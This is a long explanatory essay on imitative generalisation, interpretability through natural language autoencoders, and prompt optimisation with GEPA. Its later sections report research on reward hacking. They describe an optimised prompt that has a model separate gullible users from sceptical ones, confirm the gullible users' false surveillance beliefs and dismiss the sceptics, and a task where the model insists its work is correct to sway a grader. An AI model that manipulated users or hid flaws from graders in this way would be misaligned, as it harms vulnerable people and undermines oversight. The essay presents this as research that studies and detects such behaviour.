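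Irving reached a similar conclusion in his notes, where he said that z would likely be the weights. In this version, the statements of z are not stored but generated when someone asks for them. He described Christiano's hope as a process of amplification or debate that contains a "homomorphic image" of the network, a copy that preserves the relations between its parts. Each step in the network's computation would then have a counterpart in an argument that people can follow. Irving doubted that this was practical. He suggested that overseers might have to set some questions aside as uncertain, and hoped they could settle enough of the rest for the method to be useful.

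If z is a network that people have learned to read, imitative generalisation is close to Microscope AI, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's idea of learning from a trained network without deploying it. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* gives two reasons why this might be safe: nobody deploys anything resembling an agent, and people inspect every concept before relying on it, so they may notice one that would generalise badly.

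Microscope AI and imitative generalisation both need a form in which people can understand everything a network knows, and either could fail if no such form exists. Microscope AI trains the network first and then extracts a readable object, whereas imitative generalisation searches among readable objects from the start. *notes on learning the prior* suggests that this difference may disappear if the readable object, z, has to be the network's weights, because the search would then amount to training a network and interpreting it.

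Even then, imitative generalisation would differ from Microscope AI in some ways. It scores the interpretation by how well people predict with it, then trains a final model on their answers. Barnes's labellers also run the annotated network on each new photograph, which Microscope AI rules out. If they do little more than copy its output, they lose the safety that Microscope AI gets from keeping the network out of use.

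Barnes gave the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of every significant neuron and layer in several image networks, as an example of what a readable object might look like. She reported that its creators learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by playing with it. This is encouraging, but people already knew how to tell dog breeds apart, so it doesn't show whether people can learn something from a network that nobody knew before.

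### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Chess allows a harder test. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any person without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

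The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a decision. They took a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen and a worse line from the same position, then looked for a list of numbers v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·a_t⁺ ≥ v·a_t⁻ at every step t.

Here a_t⁺ and a_t⁻ are the activations t moves into the line AlphaZero chose and the worse line, respectively. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present in the chosen line as in the worse one at every t. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries in v, sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant detail.

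This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to only one position. The researchers kept a candidate only if they could teach it to a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the finished program less than 20% of the time. They trained this version on example positions for the concept and tested it on new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only concepts that positions from AlphaZero's own games could represent better than positions from human games.

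Each grandmaster then worked on three or four of the surviving concepts, with a different set for each player. In the first phase they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second they saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero would play. In the third they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

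| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues reported an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the gains and losses they list would give a standard error of at least 0.3 if the thirteen concepts were independent, though they may have calculated theirs in another way. The average gain would still be more than twice this larger error, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

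The researchers presented the study as a proof of concept and gave several reasons for caution. There were only four participants, and the new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. The teaching may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, though the researchers thought this less likely because these players look for such moves all the time. They had controlled for this effect with the student network, which learned less from random positions than from examples of a concept, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison.

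One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to draw a pawn attack, then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour left the enemy king slightly weaker, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

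The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples, with no written description. The researchers thought it difficult to label the concepts without oversimplifying them. They argued that describing a new idea in ordinary language tends to make it sound like a familiar one, and that a new concept may need a new word. They also admitted that it was not immediately clear what two of their own examples of the same concept had in common.

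A z for chess might therefore have to contain solved positions as well as text. People could use it to make predictions, as the grandmasters did. But assigning a prior to such a collection is harder, because a solved position contains no general claim whose plausibility a person could judge. The study also tested only ideas that had already passed a teachability test, so it gives no estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

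Some of that knowledge may have no human counterpart. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may represent concepts that people lack, or they may have discarded information that is no longer needed to choose a move.

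### Describing activations in words

Researchers have also tried to describe the contents of a network directly in language. Their methods produce something like the notes on Barnes's annotated network, and the researchers need a way to check whether the notes are accurate.

One common approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each of the original network's activations as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary. People or models then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it responds. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models trained to write such labels for features of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tested them on 1,550 features kept out of training, using two measures. In the first, a language model compared each new description with a reference description, and its judgements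 agreed with people's about 81% of the time. The second, the simulator score, is closer to imitative generalisation. A model reads only the description and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to various texts, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real responses.

Natural language autoencoders dispense with the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together at Anthropic. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for text from which the reconstructor succeeds. The researchers measured success as the fraction of variance explained,

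FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation),

which is 0 for a reconstructor that only guesses the mean and 1 for a perfect one. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, nothing in this objective requires readable English. The models write it because they begin by imitating ordinary summaries, and a penalty discourages them from drifting away.

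People have learned new things from the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. In another test, they took a description of a planned rhyme, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout, and used the edited text to alter the activation. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time, which is some evidence that the description had captured the plan.

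The likelihood imitator learns only from people's judgements, but the reconstructor learns from the correct activations, so it can learn meanings for words that differ from the ones people use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such hidden codes by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, so they concluded that there was little sign of a code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a further check, which is to give the same text to a reconstructor that was not trained with the verbalizer. If false wording helps only the original reconstructor, then it and the verbalizer have developed a hidden code.

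Descriptions can also be tested separately by whether a reader can answer questions from them alone. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders Anthropic had released, using a language model as the reader. The model identified properties of the original text, such as topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A second judge compared the individual claims in each description with the original text and found more than 75% of them unsupported or contradicted. In one case the original text gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three different names, all wrong.

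These results are compatible because the descriptions tend to get the subject right and the details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description of a text on Korean history might name a king whom the text never mentions. They advised readers to trust single details less than general themes or claims that recur across neighbouring words. A claim that the text does not support may still be true of the network's internal state, so *how robust are natural language autoencoders* calls a description of a baking recipe as a text about dogs "implausible" rather than false. But an overseer who uses the notes to answer new questions cannot tell which details to ignore.

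Reconstruction also fails to reward some true information. Lek and colleagues gave the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's guess does not improve. They proposed a different training signal that can reward such partial information. On three models, it kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

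*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether reconstruction can pick out a true description from false ones. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than fluent descriptions that differed from it by one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, because small edits hardly affect the reconstruction. Changing one token, roughly a word, turned the reconstructed activation by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction from the unedited text already missed its target by 22 degrees. Developers who scored an annotated network in this way could tell which note belonged to which part, but a note that was right about the dog and wrong about its ears would score almost as well as a fully correct one.

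## How the instructions are searched for

Training a neural network is also a search, and it is fast because the computer can calculate which direction to search in. The weights are numbers, so a standard procedure called backpropagation can calculate the gradient, which lists the rate at which the error would change as each weight increased. A single pass through a batch of examples gives the gradient for every weight, even if there are billions, and training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

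*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* points out that text has no gradient. The computer can't move from "fluffy" to "smooth" in small steps, so it can only swap one word for the other and score the result. A guidebook of 10,000 words, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 500 million possible one-word changes, and most of them make it worse. Useful changes often involve many words at once. For example, splitting an entry on sled dogs into one for huskies and one for malamutes may improve the guidebook, but the half-finished versions may score worse than the original.

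Scoring is also slow, since a full score on a million photographs takes a million calls to the likelihood imitator. A random sample takes fewer calls but gives a noisier score. Suppose one guidebook beats another by an average of 0.01 in log-probability per photograph, and the difference varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over n photographs the standard error is 0.5/√n, so the search needs about 10,000 photographs before the difference is twice its standard error. Most improvements to a long guidebook will be small, because a better paragraph on one rare breed changes few predictions.

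A search for high scores also finds instructions that score well because of the imitators' errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from a system that used a language model as a judge. A prompt change that adopted vocabulary the judge favoured raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. An imitator of human judgement could give a guidebook a high score for similar reasons.

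### Imitating how people explore

In Christiano's remedy, people first write candidate instructions from scratch or alter the current ones, for example by adding ear shape to the entry on huskies. Their changes are far more useful than random word swaps, but people are too slow to make all the changes a long search needs. Developers would therefore train a generative model to imitate how people explore possible instructions.

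Such a model can produce each text from a short list of numbers, called a latent vector. Call the vector u and the text it produces G(u). If the model has learned well, a small change in u gives a slightly different guidebook that still reads like something a person might propose. The computer can then search over u. The imitators would take u as input in place of the text, which makes their scores smooth functions of u, so backpropagation gives the gradient of

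log prior(u) + Σ log P(y | x, u).

This is the objective from before, with u standing for the instructions it encodes. The search would run as follows:

1. People write and alter instructions, and developers train G to imitate them.
2. Developers choose a starting u and show people G(u). People judge how plausible it is and use it to answer questions.
3. Developers train the two imitators to predict these judgements from u.
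4. The computer moves u a short distance along the gradient, using a sample of D.
5. People judge instructions near the new u, developers retrain the imitators, and the search returns to step 4.

Because the moves are short, the imitators only have to be accurate near the current u. Christiano thought that such an imitator might not be much harder to train than a predictor that used no instructions. But a local search can get stuck. For example, a guidebook organised by coat colour may be better than all its close variants but worse than one organised by body shape.

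Christiano relied on the hope that the exploration model would be easy to learn compared with the rest of the procedure, and that searching its latent space would be strictly easier than searching over neural networks. He thought both were quite plausible but offered no experiments. The latent space is easier to search partly because it leaves things out. If no labeller ever thinks of describing the angle of a dog's shoulder, there may be no point u in the latent space that produces a guidebook with that description.

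Drawing more proposals and keeping the best one makes up for this only slowly. Wahi cites a bound on how far this selection can move the results from what the proposer normally writes. With n proposals, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 8.2 for 10,000 proposals, and raising it by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many proposals. Instructions that a proposer would write once in a billion attempts are out of reach in practice, so the proposer has to improve.

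### A proposer better than any person

Christiano wanted to improve the proposer by amplification. In the dog example, a person asked to improve the guidebook could have one AI assistant find the breeds that labellers most often get wrong. Other assistants could collect the mislabelled photographs, look for what they have in common, draft a new paragraph and check it against the rest of the guidebook. The person would then combine the results into a proposal. Developers would train a model on such proposals and repeat the process with its help, so after several rounds the proposals would draw on more work than any person could do.

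If the instructions are as long as a library, the proposer is the model M_z, which produces any passage on request. Christiano would give it the latent vector u as a second input, so that changing u changes the whole library. The imitators would receive u and query M_z for passages as needed, because neither the library nor M_z, itself a large network, could be given to them as input. The search would end with a vector u*, and people would read the instructions only through M_z. Christiano called training such a proposer an open machine-learning problem, similar to making amplification work for answering questions.

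A compact vector also limits how much the search can learn from D. If u has 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it can carry at most 16,000 bits about D, about as much as a page of plain text. The rest of the library has to come from M_z, which may have learned some of it from D if the assistants consulted the data while making their proposals. If M_z can't supply the rest, u must be larger, perhaps as large as a network's weights.

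### GEPA: rewriting a prompt after reading its failures

The nearest working counterpart to this search is prompt optimisation, in which a language model rewrites the instructions, or prompt, that another language model follows. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, introduced a method that has become a standard point of comparison. It changes the prompt and leaves the model's weights fixed.

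GEPA starts with a simple prompt, a set of training questions, a validation set and a limit on rollouts, where a rollout is one scored run of the system on one question. It scores the starting prompt on the validation set and puts it in a pool, then repeats a cycle. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the system on three training questions, recording the model's reasoning, its answers and any comments from the scoring program, such as an error message or a list of documents the system failed to find. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three questions. If the average score improves, it adds the new prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set. When it reaches the rollout limit, it returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

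The written diagnosis partly serves as a gradient, since it suggests which change would help. One system in the study had to search Wikipedia twice to answer a question, and its starting prompt was just an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. After optimisation, the prompt was about a page long and included an explanation that the second search should look for what the first had missed. It gave the example that if the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. The rewriting model is always instructed to find specialised facts in the examples and include them, because the assistant may not have them later. Those facts are the kind of content that z is meant to contain in imitative generalisation.

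GEPA records which prompts score highest on each validation question and discards any prompt that another one dominates. It then picks one of the rest to revise, with probability proportional to the number of questions on which that prompt leads. A prompt with a poor average can therefore survive if it solves questions that the others fail. On four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 when the search always revised the best prompt and 5.11 when it kept the top four.

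### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. They applied both methods to Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

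| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that draw on several articles | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench: following precise constraints | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer: finding the articles needed to check a claim | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: using an outside model without leaking private details | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
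| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |

GEPA averaged 54.85 and GRPO 48.91. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO is based only on the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its best IFBench prompt. Over the full runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer. Most of GEPA's rollouts were for validation, and the researchers report that it needed 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts. With GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, the six GEPA runs cost $86 in total.

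Most of GEPA's lead comes from the two tasks that involve searching Wikipedia, where a few sentences can explain a better strategy. On competition mathematics, where a general rule is less help, GRPO answered 9 more of the 150 questions correctly. GEPA also received more information, such as which documents were still missing, while GRPO received only a number. Wahi notes that richer feedback could help a search whether it changes text or weights, so the results do not isolate the advantage of changing text rather than weights.

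The training sets had no more than 150 questions each, whereas imitative generalisation is meant for datasets too large to study, where ordinary training has far more to learn from. IFBench is closer to that setting in one respect, because its test used kinds of constraint that were absent from training. On that test, GEPA gained 1.7 points and GRPO lost 1.0. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different prompts scored 28.23, well below the starting prompt, so written instructions can also fail under distribution shift.

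### Results from 2026

*AdaGEPA* (2026) describes a later version of GEPA that chooses more carefully which feedback to use. With half as many rollouts as GEPA, it found prompts that scored 7.69 points higher on new dialogues involving services used in the search, and 5.19 points higher on services that were not.

Other comparisons show the search stopping early. In *GFlowPO* (2026), GEPA was competitive at first on a task called Letters List but ended at 77.0% accuracy, while a method that trains the model proposing the prompts reached 95.3%. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA never found a better instruction than the original on a task that resembles fitting z to recorded labels. Each prompt in the dataset had a reply written by a person, and the model's reply scored a point if it matched the person's in whether it endorsed the user's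 action. GEPA had 1,000 training prompts and about 8,000 scoring calls. The validation set also had 1,000 prompts, so those calls would have covered only about seven full validations after the first.

Wahi separates two possible causes of such a failure. Text may be unable to express the behaviour, or the search may not have found text that can. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, including GEPA's lead author, stated that prompt optimisation alone typically cannot match the gains from updating weights. They alternated between running GEPA and running reinforcement learning with the improved prompts, then tested the new weights and prompts separately and together. On a hard version of HoVer, the model scored 11.6% with only the new weights, 10.6% with only the new prompts and 21.2% with both. On a mathematics task, almost all of a gain from 20.0% to 47.2% came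 from the weights. Because the weights and prompts had developed together, these figures don't show how far either could have improved alone, but they do show that much of what the system learned was not in the text.

Text was most useful at the start of training. In a puzzle about finding a path between two points, the untrained model almost never earned a reward, so reinforcement learning had little to reinforce and performance stayed near zero for about 250 steps. The combined method made progress by about step 50, because GEPA could read where a proposed path failed and write advice about it. A search for z might benefit in the same way from explanations of why labellers went wrong, which a likelihood score alone does not provide.

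### A trained proposer

GEPA relies on a general-purpose model to suggest revisions. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, trained a model specifically to do this, which is closer to Christiano's plan. Their 9-billion-parameter proposer reads ten questions, another model's answers to them, and whether each answer was correct. From this sample it has to infer what the other model gets wrong in general and write one prompt for the whole task. Its reward is the other model's accuracy on the same ten questions when given the prompt.

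On a collection of puzzles, the trained proposer's prompts led to 51.6% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for prompts written by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for those written by Claude Opus 5, both much larger models. On difficult reasoning problems, the proposer's prompts scored 27.5%, compared with 23.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol's and 22.2% for Claude Opus 5's. On planning problems, they scored 46.6%, below GEPA's 50.8% and Claude Opus 5's 58.1%. On all three sets of problems, training more than doubled the proposer's gain over the baseline prompt.

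The proposer could also revise prompts, although it had only been trained to write them from scratch. On the puzzles, it improved ten weak prompts by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revising its own prompts added less than 3 points on each benchmark. Better proposals therefore did not lead to the long series of further improvements that a search for a detailed z would need.

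For each benchmark, training took 12,800 attempts at writing a prompt. Singhal and colleagues also had to remove training questions that the model always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, whatever the prompt. These made up as much as half the data for some benchmarks. Christiano's proposer would instead learn by imitating people who have AI assistants. Rewarding a model for accuracy doesn't train it to propose what a person would, so it may find better prompts but could also move further from anything people would consider plausible.

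### How prompt optimisation differs from imitative generalisation

In all these experiments the reader is a language model, which may respond to wording that would mean nothing to a person and has already learned much of what the prompt leaves out. The prompts work for more than one model. When GPT-4.1 mini was given the prompts that Agrawal and colleagues had found with Qwen3 8B, its average score rose from 53.03 to 62.03. Optimising the prompts for GPT-4.1 mini itself gave 65.22. Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether people would do better with the prompts.

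Such a test looks feasible. If each rollout were replaced by a person spending one minute on a question, GEPA's largest run would take about 118 person-hours. A small search could therefore use human labellers instead of a likelihood imitator, though labellers might remember earlier versions of the instructions.

Prompt optimisers also use a different score, based on correct answers rather than the probability that a reader gives to each recorded answer. A prompt can raise this score without adding any knowledge of the subject. For example, in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to give only the final answer and to follow the answer key's conventions, such as exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had nearly matched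 the key now matched it.

GEPA selects prompts by their validation score, without using a human prior. If its rewriting model proposed a rule about snow because all the huskies stood on snow, and the rule raised the validation score, GEPA would keep it. The validation questions usually come from the same pool as the training questions, so they would not reveal the mistake. The proposals reflect what a language model tends to write, but that is still a neural network's prior rather than a human one. Developers could add a human prior by asking people to compare the candidate prompts and including their judgements in the score.

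### What the search would cost

Christiano thought imitative generalisation would be competitive only if finding the instructions z were nearly as easy as fitting one network to D, and he expected it to be harder. Ordinary training learns a single function from questions to answers, whereas imitative generalisation needs a predictor whose answers also depend on the instructions, and has to train it while the instructions are still changing. It also needs a proposer, an imitator of the human prior and a final model, and people have to supply judgements throughout.

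If each of these models took about as much compute as ordinary training, the total would be several times higher. Developers might accept that, since they could use the same instructions for many later tasks. A more serious problem would arise if the compute needed for the search grew much faster than the amount of knowledge in z. The experiments with prompts are too small to rule this out. The texts in them are a few pages long at most, and the search is efficient mainly in the early stage, when a few explanations fix the most common mistakes. Competing with a network trained on billions of examples would depend on the later stage, where each gain is small and takes many examples to detect.

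The annotated network would avoid part of this problem, because the search would lack a gradient only for the notes. But every change to the weights may change how plausible the notes are. To give a gradient for that judgement, the imitator of the human prior would have to take the whole network as input, which Christiano thought would not really be feasible even with M_z.

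## Whether optimised instructions stay readable and true

In the comments on *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano explained why he expected the search to keep the instructions, z, readable without any rule requiring it. The instructions are used only to help a person predict an answer. A passage that the person cannot understand does not help them predict, so it cannot improve the fit to D, and it may make z look less plausible.

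The likelihood imitator predicts what a person holding z would answer, but knowledge of the data could still end up in the imitator instead of in z. The search could then succeed with z almost empty, and nobody would learn anything from reading it.

### Steiner's objection and the reply

Charlie Steiner, who raised this in the comments, could not see what separated z from the imitator once developers optimised both together. He expected the imitator to have many more parameters than z, and so more room to store facts about the world. If z were large, it might also contain patterns that pass such facts to the imitator without looking much like human writing.

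Steiner thought developers could limit the second problem by training another model to tell z from human text. Some incomprehensible material would still get through, because a test strict enough to stop all of it would also stop z from going beyond what people know. He saw no similar way to limit the imitator. If developers penalised it for predicting well from a random z, it could learn to recognise when z was random and "play dead". He also doubted there was a clear line between understanding the language of z and having a model of the world.

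Christiano replied that the imitator gains nothing by storing facts about D, because it is trained to match the person's answer, not the recorded label. Suppose a labeller with a poor guidebook gives "husky" a probability of 0.01 for a photograph of a husky. An imitator that recognised the dog and answered 0.95 would mispredict the labeller. Its loss under the usual training objective would be about 2.97, compared with about 0.06 for matching the labeller. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* treats it as a failure when a model gives only "human-like" answers despite knowing better ones. The likelihood imitator is meant to give human-like answers, so anything people don't already know has to come from z.

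Steiner had assumed that amplification would make the imitator more accurate about the data. After the reply, he understood that amplification would only extend human predictions to longer instructions, for example by splitting z into pieces for copies of the imitator trained on shorter texts. Christiano confirmed this, comparing the amplified overseer to a programming language and z to a program written in it.

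The reply addresses facts that the imitator might learn from D, but not the imitator's mistakes. The search ranks candidates by the imitators' scores, and people see only some of the candidates. The search therefore keeps a passage if it helps the imitator produce the recorded answers. The imitator must accurately predict how people would respond to it for this to be evidence that the passage would help a person.

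### Prompts that describe how to cheat

Prompt optimisation allows a partial test of whether useful text stays readable. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA, a method in which a language model rewrites a prompt after reading its failures. They applied it to three tasks whose rewards they had deliberately made exploitable. A model is reward hacking when it earns reward by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task as intended.

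When reinforcement learning teaches a model to hack, the strategy is stored in its weights. People usually look for signs of it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, but a model can make a quick decision without writing anything about it. Biddulph and Carroll expected a prompt to reveal more, because GEPA can pass on a strategy only through the prompt.

The first task, Hinted MMLU, used multiple-choice exam questions from a standard collection. Half of them came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favoured following the hint where there was one and answering correctly elsewhere. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers and its mistakes never match a hint. If it ignores the hints, it is right on 80% of the questions but earns a reward on only 40%. If it follows them, it is right on only 40% but earns a reward on 90%.

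In the second task, Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users asked about incorrect or speculative ideas. The model could see "memories" of each user's earlier conversations, which showed whether the user had followed AI advice without checking it or had been sceptical. The reward favoured agreeing with the trusting users, so the model could earn more by working out who was gullible and encouraging only their delusions. Earlier work by Carroll partly inspired the task. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) had argued that training on users' approval gives a model an incentive to manipulate those who are vulnerable to it.

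In the third task, Word Chain, a model had to link words through familiar phrases, such as ROCK to ROLL to DICE using "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". The model then had to criticise its own chain, and a second model read the criticism before grading. Admitting a flaw could lead the grader to reject a link, so the model did better by insisting its work was correct.

Biddulph and Carroll compared prompted models with models trained by reinforcement learning across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether the prompts described the hack and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it. On all three tasks, a clear majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack. Trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently.

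One prompt from Targeted Sycophancy set out the whole procedure. It instructed the model to search the user's memories for signs of scepticism, such as consulting doctors, lawyers or union representatives, or for signs of blind trust. The model should then dismiss a sceptical user's suspicion, citing psychology, stress or fatigue, and confirm a trusting user's suspicion, citing hidden surveillance or quantum mechanics. In the prompt's examples, the model tells a sceptical user that there is no evidence that tiles are tracking them, and tells a trusting user that industrial surveillance is a documented reality. The trained models very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to how trusting they were.

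The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks on which a model can hack without reasoning in writing. The chain of thought may reveal more when a hack takes planning, as it often does in programming. But imitative generalisation is supposed to bring out judgements like those in Targeted Sycophancy, which a model can make without putting them into words.

### Deleting the unwanted passages

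A readable prompt can also be edited. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the passages that described reward hacking and keep the rest, which they called sanitising. The exploitable reward generally fell, the rate of hacking fell, and performance on what they actually wanted rose. The model could still use the prompts' legitimate advice, such as how to find the best answer or organise a reply.

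Many instructions in the prompts did nothing useful. The prompt for Targeted Sycophancy, for example, also had rules for bold type, headings and paragraph order. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic method for removing the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to the reward. On this prompt, it left little more than descriptions of the two kinds of user and what to tell each of them. In their illustration, deleting the hack from the shortened prompt would leave advice to state that there is no scientific evidence, cite psychology and stress, and recommend therapy. They did not combine shortening and sanitising in their experiments.

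Deleting the hack removed the false statements to trusting users, but the remaining advice still depended on a pattern in the training questions. That advice is safe for the simulated users, whose ideas were all incorrect or speculative, but a real user whose employer was watching them would be told that there was no evidence and that they should seek therapy.

In imitative generalisation, people's doubts count only once in the score, so a large enough dataset can outweigh them. Deleting a passage amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no amount of data can overcome. However, developers delete passages only after the search has finished, so GEPA cannot look for a legitimate strategy to replace the deleted one. If developers ran the search again, it might find the same hack in other words.

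### What the prompts failed to capture

On two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggested that some strategies may be hard to express in language. GEPA may also miss strategies that a prompt could express, because it makes a few large changes while reinforcement learning makes many small ones.

They narrowed the gap with a teacher, a model already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. They gave GEPA examples of the teacher's work as it revised the prompt, and performance improved even when the examples left out the teacher's chain of thought. The method could therefore help people understand a model whose reasoning is missing or unreadable. Developers of imitative generalisation could similarly use a source model to suggest what the instructions should contain, while still scoring the instructions against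 recorded labels.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares prompts and reinforcement learning as ways to find exploits in systems of rules, which is a related problem. It used one historical, realistic set of rules, as well as synthetic and fictional sets with exploits planted in them. The figures below are recall, the percentage of the exploits that each method found.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
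|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Evolved prompts | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Repeatedly revised prompts | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Best of several samples | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |

When trained and tested on the same set, reinforcement learning beat the evolved prompts only on the historical rules, where several exploits could interact. But a model trained only on the historical rules beat models trained directly on each planted set by more than 15 points. It scored above roughly 67% on both planted sets, well ahead of the evolved prompts. This score is inflated because it comes from the best of several training checkpoints. Still, the result suggests that training on realistic cases can teach a general skill that prompts evolved for each set do not match.

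A prompt can also omit a hack because the model needs no instruction to perform it. In an early version of Word Chain, the user asked the model to assess its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye". Even before optimisation, the model often wrote no criticism, so the prompt didn't need to discourage criticism. Biddulph and Carroll changed the request to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. Similarly, z need not record an assumption that its readers already make. If every labeller already took snow as a sign of a husky, the guidebook could omit the snow rule without losing any of the rule's benefit.

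### The link to imitative generalisation

Biddulph linked an improved version of the paper on 3 June 2026. In the forum discussion, one commenter saw big similarities to imitative generalisation. They considered that approach theoretically promising but underspecified, and knew of no other empirical work on it. The experiments share a central step with imitative generalisation, in which the search has to store its findings in text that another reader then applies.

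As in the other GEPA experiments, however, the reader is a language model and there is no human prior. The results therefore show that a search can produce text that people can read, but not that people would predict better with it or that a human prior would have rejected the hacks.

The discussion also produced some suggestions for further work. One was to repeat the search from different random starting points and see whether the resulting prompts agree. Another was to turn as much of a trained model's behaviour as possible into a prompt, then examine what the prompt had missed. Researchers could compare the average activations of the trained and prompted models, interpret the difference with a sparse autoencoder, add what they found to the prompt and run GEPA again. A third suggestion was to train a model to behave as if it always had the sanitised prompt, which resembles the training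 of the final model in imitative generalisation.

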